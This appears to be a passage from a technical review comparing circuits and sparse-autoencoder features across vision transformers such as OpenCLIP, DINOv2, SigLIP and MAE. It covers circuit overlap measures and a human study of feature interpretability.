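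Part of this difference may come from the way the circuits are traced. For OpenCLIP, Ding and colleagues started from the similarity between the image and the concept's name, as encoded by the text encoder. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so they used the average vector of the concept's other icons, or a vector built from the features most closely associated with the concept. About 97% of the icons in the collection do not contain the concept's name, so a circuit traced from such an average is unlikely to rely on the letters, even if DINOv2 can detect them.

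Ding and colleagues also tested OpenCLIP's circuits by adding noise to the circuits' most important features. At the highest noise level, the probability of the correct concept typically fell by a factor of 4 to 30, depending on how much of the circuit they disturbed. The same noise in an equal number of features outside the circuit had almost no effect. They report no such test for DINOv2, so its circuits are less certain.

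Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, provide further causal evidence for a text pathway in OpenCLIP. Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks rather than between learned features. To find the circuit for a misleading word, they used pairs of images with and without the word. They tested the connections one at a time, replacing each connection's value with its value from the image without the word, and removed the connection from the circuit if the model's answer hardly changed.

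They then calculated how the word changes the activity of each component in the circuit and subtracted this change when the model ran on new images. Before the intervention, the model answered with the written word for 39.1% of images with large printed words. The intervention reduced this to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Intervening on random sets of the same number of connections did not have this effect.

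Together with the SigLIP features that respond to both a star and the word "star", these results suggest that language-supervised models can connect written words to meanings in a way that other models lack or use less. DINOv2 can probably detect letters, since *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* shows a DINOv2 circuit for typewriter keyboards that includes features for the characters on the keys. Captions seem to add the link between a word and the thing it names. This is a difference in training data as much as in the loss.

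### How much overlap to expect

If two models' circuits overlap only partly, the models need not work differently, because repeated extraction from a single model does not give identical circuits either. Żukowska and colleagues extracted circuits for the same class from different samples of images and compared them by Jaccard similarity, the number of connections that both circuits contain divided by the number that at least one contains:

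$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The values were between 0.6 and 0.8, so two circuits of equal size would share 75% to 89% of their connections. By comparison, two random circuits that each contain a tenth of all connections would have a similarity of about 0.05 (0.01/0.19).

Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy. If either of two connections is enough for the task, the method can remove one, and small differences between the images may determine which one stays. They suggest that a class has a range of plausible circuits rather than one true circuit. Circuits for similar classes, such as two breeds of corgi, still overlap more than circuits for a corgi and a revolver.

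A comparison between models should therefore use 0.6 to 0.8, not 1, as the value for a perfect match. But the score cannot be applied directly to two separately trained models, because the order of the 12 heads in a layer is arbitrary. Renumbering the heads would lower the Jaccard similarity with the original without changing what the network computes. Researchers would first have to match the components by function, and they would also need a second baseline from two models trained with the same objective but different random initializations. Żukowska and colleagues extracted circuits from OpenCLIP and a supervised ViT, but compared circuits only within OpenCLIP.

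### Local features and human interpretability

Most comparisons of features depend on people looking at images and naming what a feature responds to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can do this for six vision transformers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the models' final representations and selected the features that matter most for ImageNet classification. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a feature, with heatmaps of where it is active, and an image generated to activate it.

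In one task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. The score depends on how strongly the feature is active there compared with the rest of the image, and a click on a point of average activation scores 50 out of 100. In another task, they described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions were. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

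| Model | Location score | Agreement of descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The supervised ViT-B has the most interpretable features. This may be partly because the study chose features by their importance for predicting ImageNet classes, the task this model was trained on. CLIP and SigLIP are far apart on the location score although both were trained on captions, so the type of objective alone does not explain the ranking.

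DINOv2's features have the lowest location score and the lowest agreement, but people were most confident about them. This is a reason for caution about concepts that researchers have named by eye in DINOv2, including the perspective features found only in that model. A convincing set of example images can suggest a meaning that does not hold for new images.

The best predictor of interpretability was how concentrated a feature's activity is within an image. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels, Colin and colleagues measured this with the Hoyer score:

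$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

For four pixels with values (1, 0, 0, 0), the score is (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1. For (1, 1, 0, 0), it is (2 − 1.41)/(2 − 1) ≈ 0.59, and for four equal values it is 0. Across the six models, the average score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the location score and 0.82 with the agreement of descriptions. ImageNet and segmentation accuracy did not correlate significantly with either.

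The correlation with the location score may be partly circular, because the same heatmaps determine both values. However, the location scores kept the same broad order when the heatmaps were made with another method, and the agreement of descriptions does not depend on the heatmaps in the same way. But six models are a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides locality.

Locality here means where a feature is active, not where attention gets its information. A feature can be active only on a dog's ear because the model used the whole image to recognise the dog. A feature for grass can be active over half the image while relying only on nearby patches. DINOv2 illustrates the difference. Its version with registers has the most persistently local attention of the models Yu and colleagues compared, yet its features were the hardest for people to locate.

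Colin and colleagues suggest that DINOv3 does better than DINOv2 because its training explicitly promotes local features. This explanation is uncertain for the Base model they tested, because that model was distilled and Gram anchoring could have affected it only through its teacher.

The study includes no purely masked model and measures a different kind of locality from that of attention, so it does not support the conclusion that masked models, with their local attention, have features that people can interpret easily.

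### Evidence on purely masked models

The available evidence on MAE concerns single abilities rather than whole circuits. Most relevantly, Tartaglini and Lepori found contour-tracking heads in MAE and in the other model families. These heads are mostly in the early layers, where the supervised ViT builds curve features from lines, so they might be part of the same circuit. But nobody seems to have traced the curve features in MAE, or tested whether the contour-tracking heads supply them in any of the models.

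MAE and DINO have similar results in *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*. They may share a mechanism, but they could also separate figure from ground through different steps.

Object binding is the best candidate for a real difference. A circuit that relies on the object signal in DINOv2's later layers may have no counterpart in MAE, where Li, Salehi and colleagues found only a weak signal. But Adeli and colleagues obtained a better result for MAE with a nonlinear probe, so MAE may instead have such a circuit that uses the information in another form.

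No published study appears to have extracted matched circuits from MAE and a contrastive model. The tools exist, and MAE and MoCo v3 would be a good pair because they differ in little besides their losses and image distortions. The comparison would not need a classifier, since a circuit's output can be the activation of an internal feature. Researchers could use artificial images to find features in both encoders that respond to a curve at the same angle, trace the inputs to those features, and test the connections by ablation. To test whether attention locality matters, they would have to record which patch each contribution comes from instead of averaging over the image.
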